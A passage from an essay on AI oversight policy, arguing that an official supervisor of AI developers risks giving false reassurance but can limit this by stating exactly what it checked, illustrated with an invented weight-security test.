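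The hardest objection to answer may be that supervision gives false reassurance. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect markets to treat even a published set of answers as a sign that someone has handled the problem. An official supervisor would be even more reassuring, and investors and customers might relax more than its work justified. Long reports don't solve this. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, points to Amodei's admission that although Anthropic's model and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit."

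A supervisor can at least state exactly what it checked. When it closed the finding in the invented example, it could say that testers had tried and failed to copy the weights from nine data centers on a certain date, and that they had not examined whether the model was safe to use. Some readers would overlook the second statement. Those readers would probably be no better informed without a supervisor, though they might be more careful.
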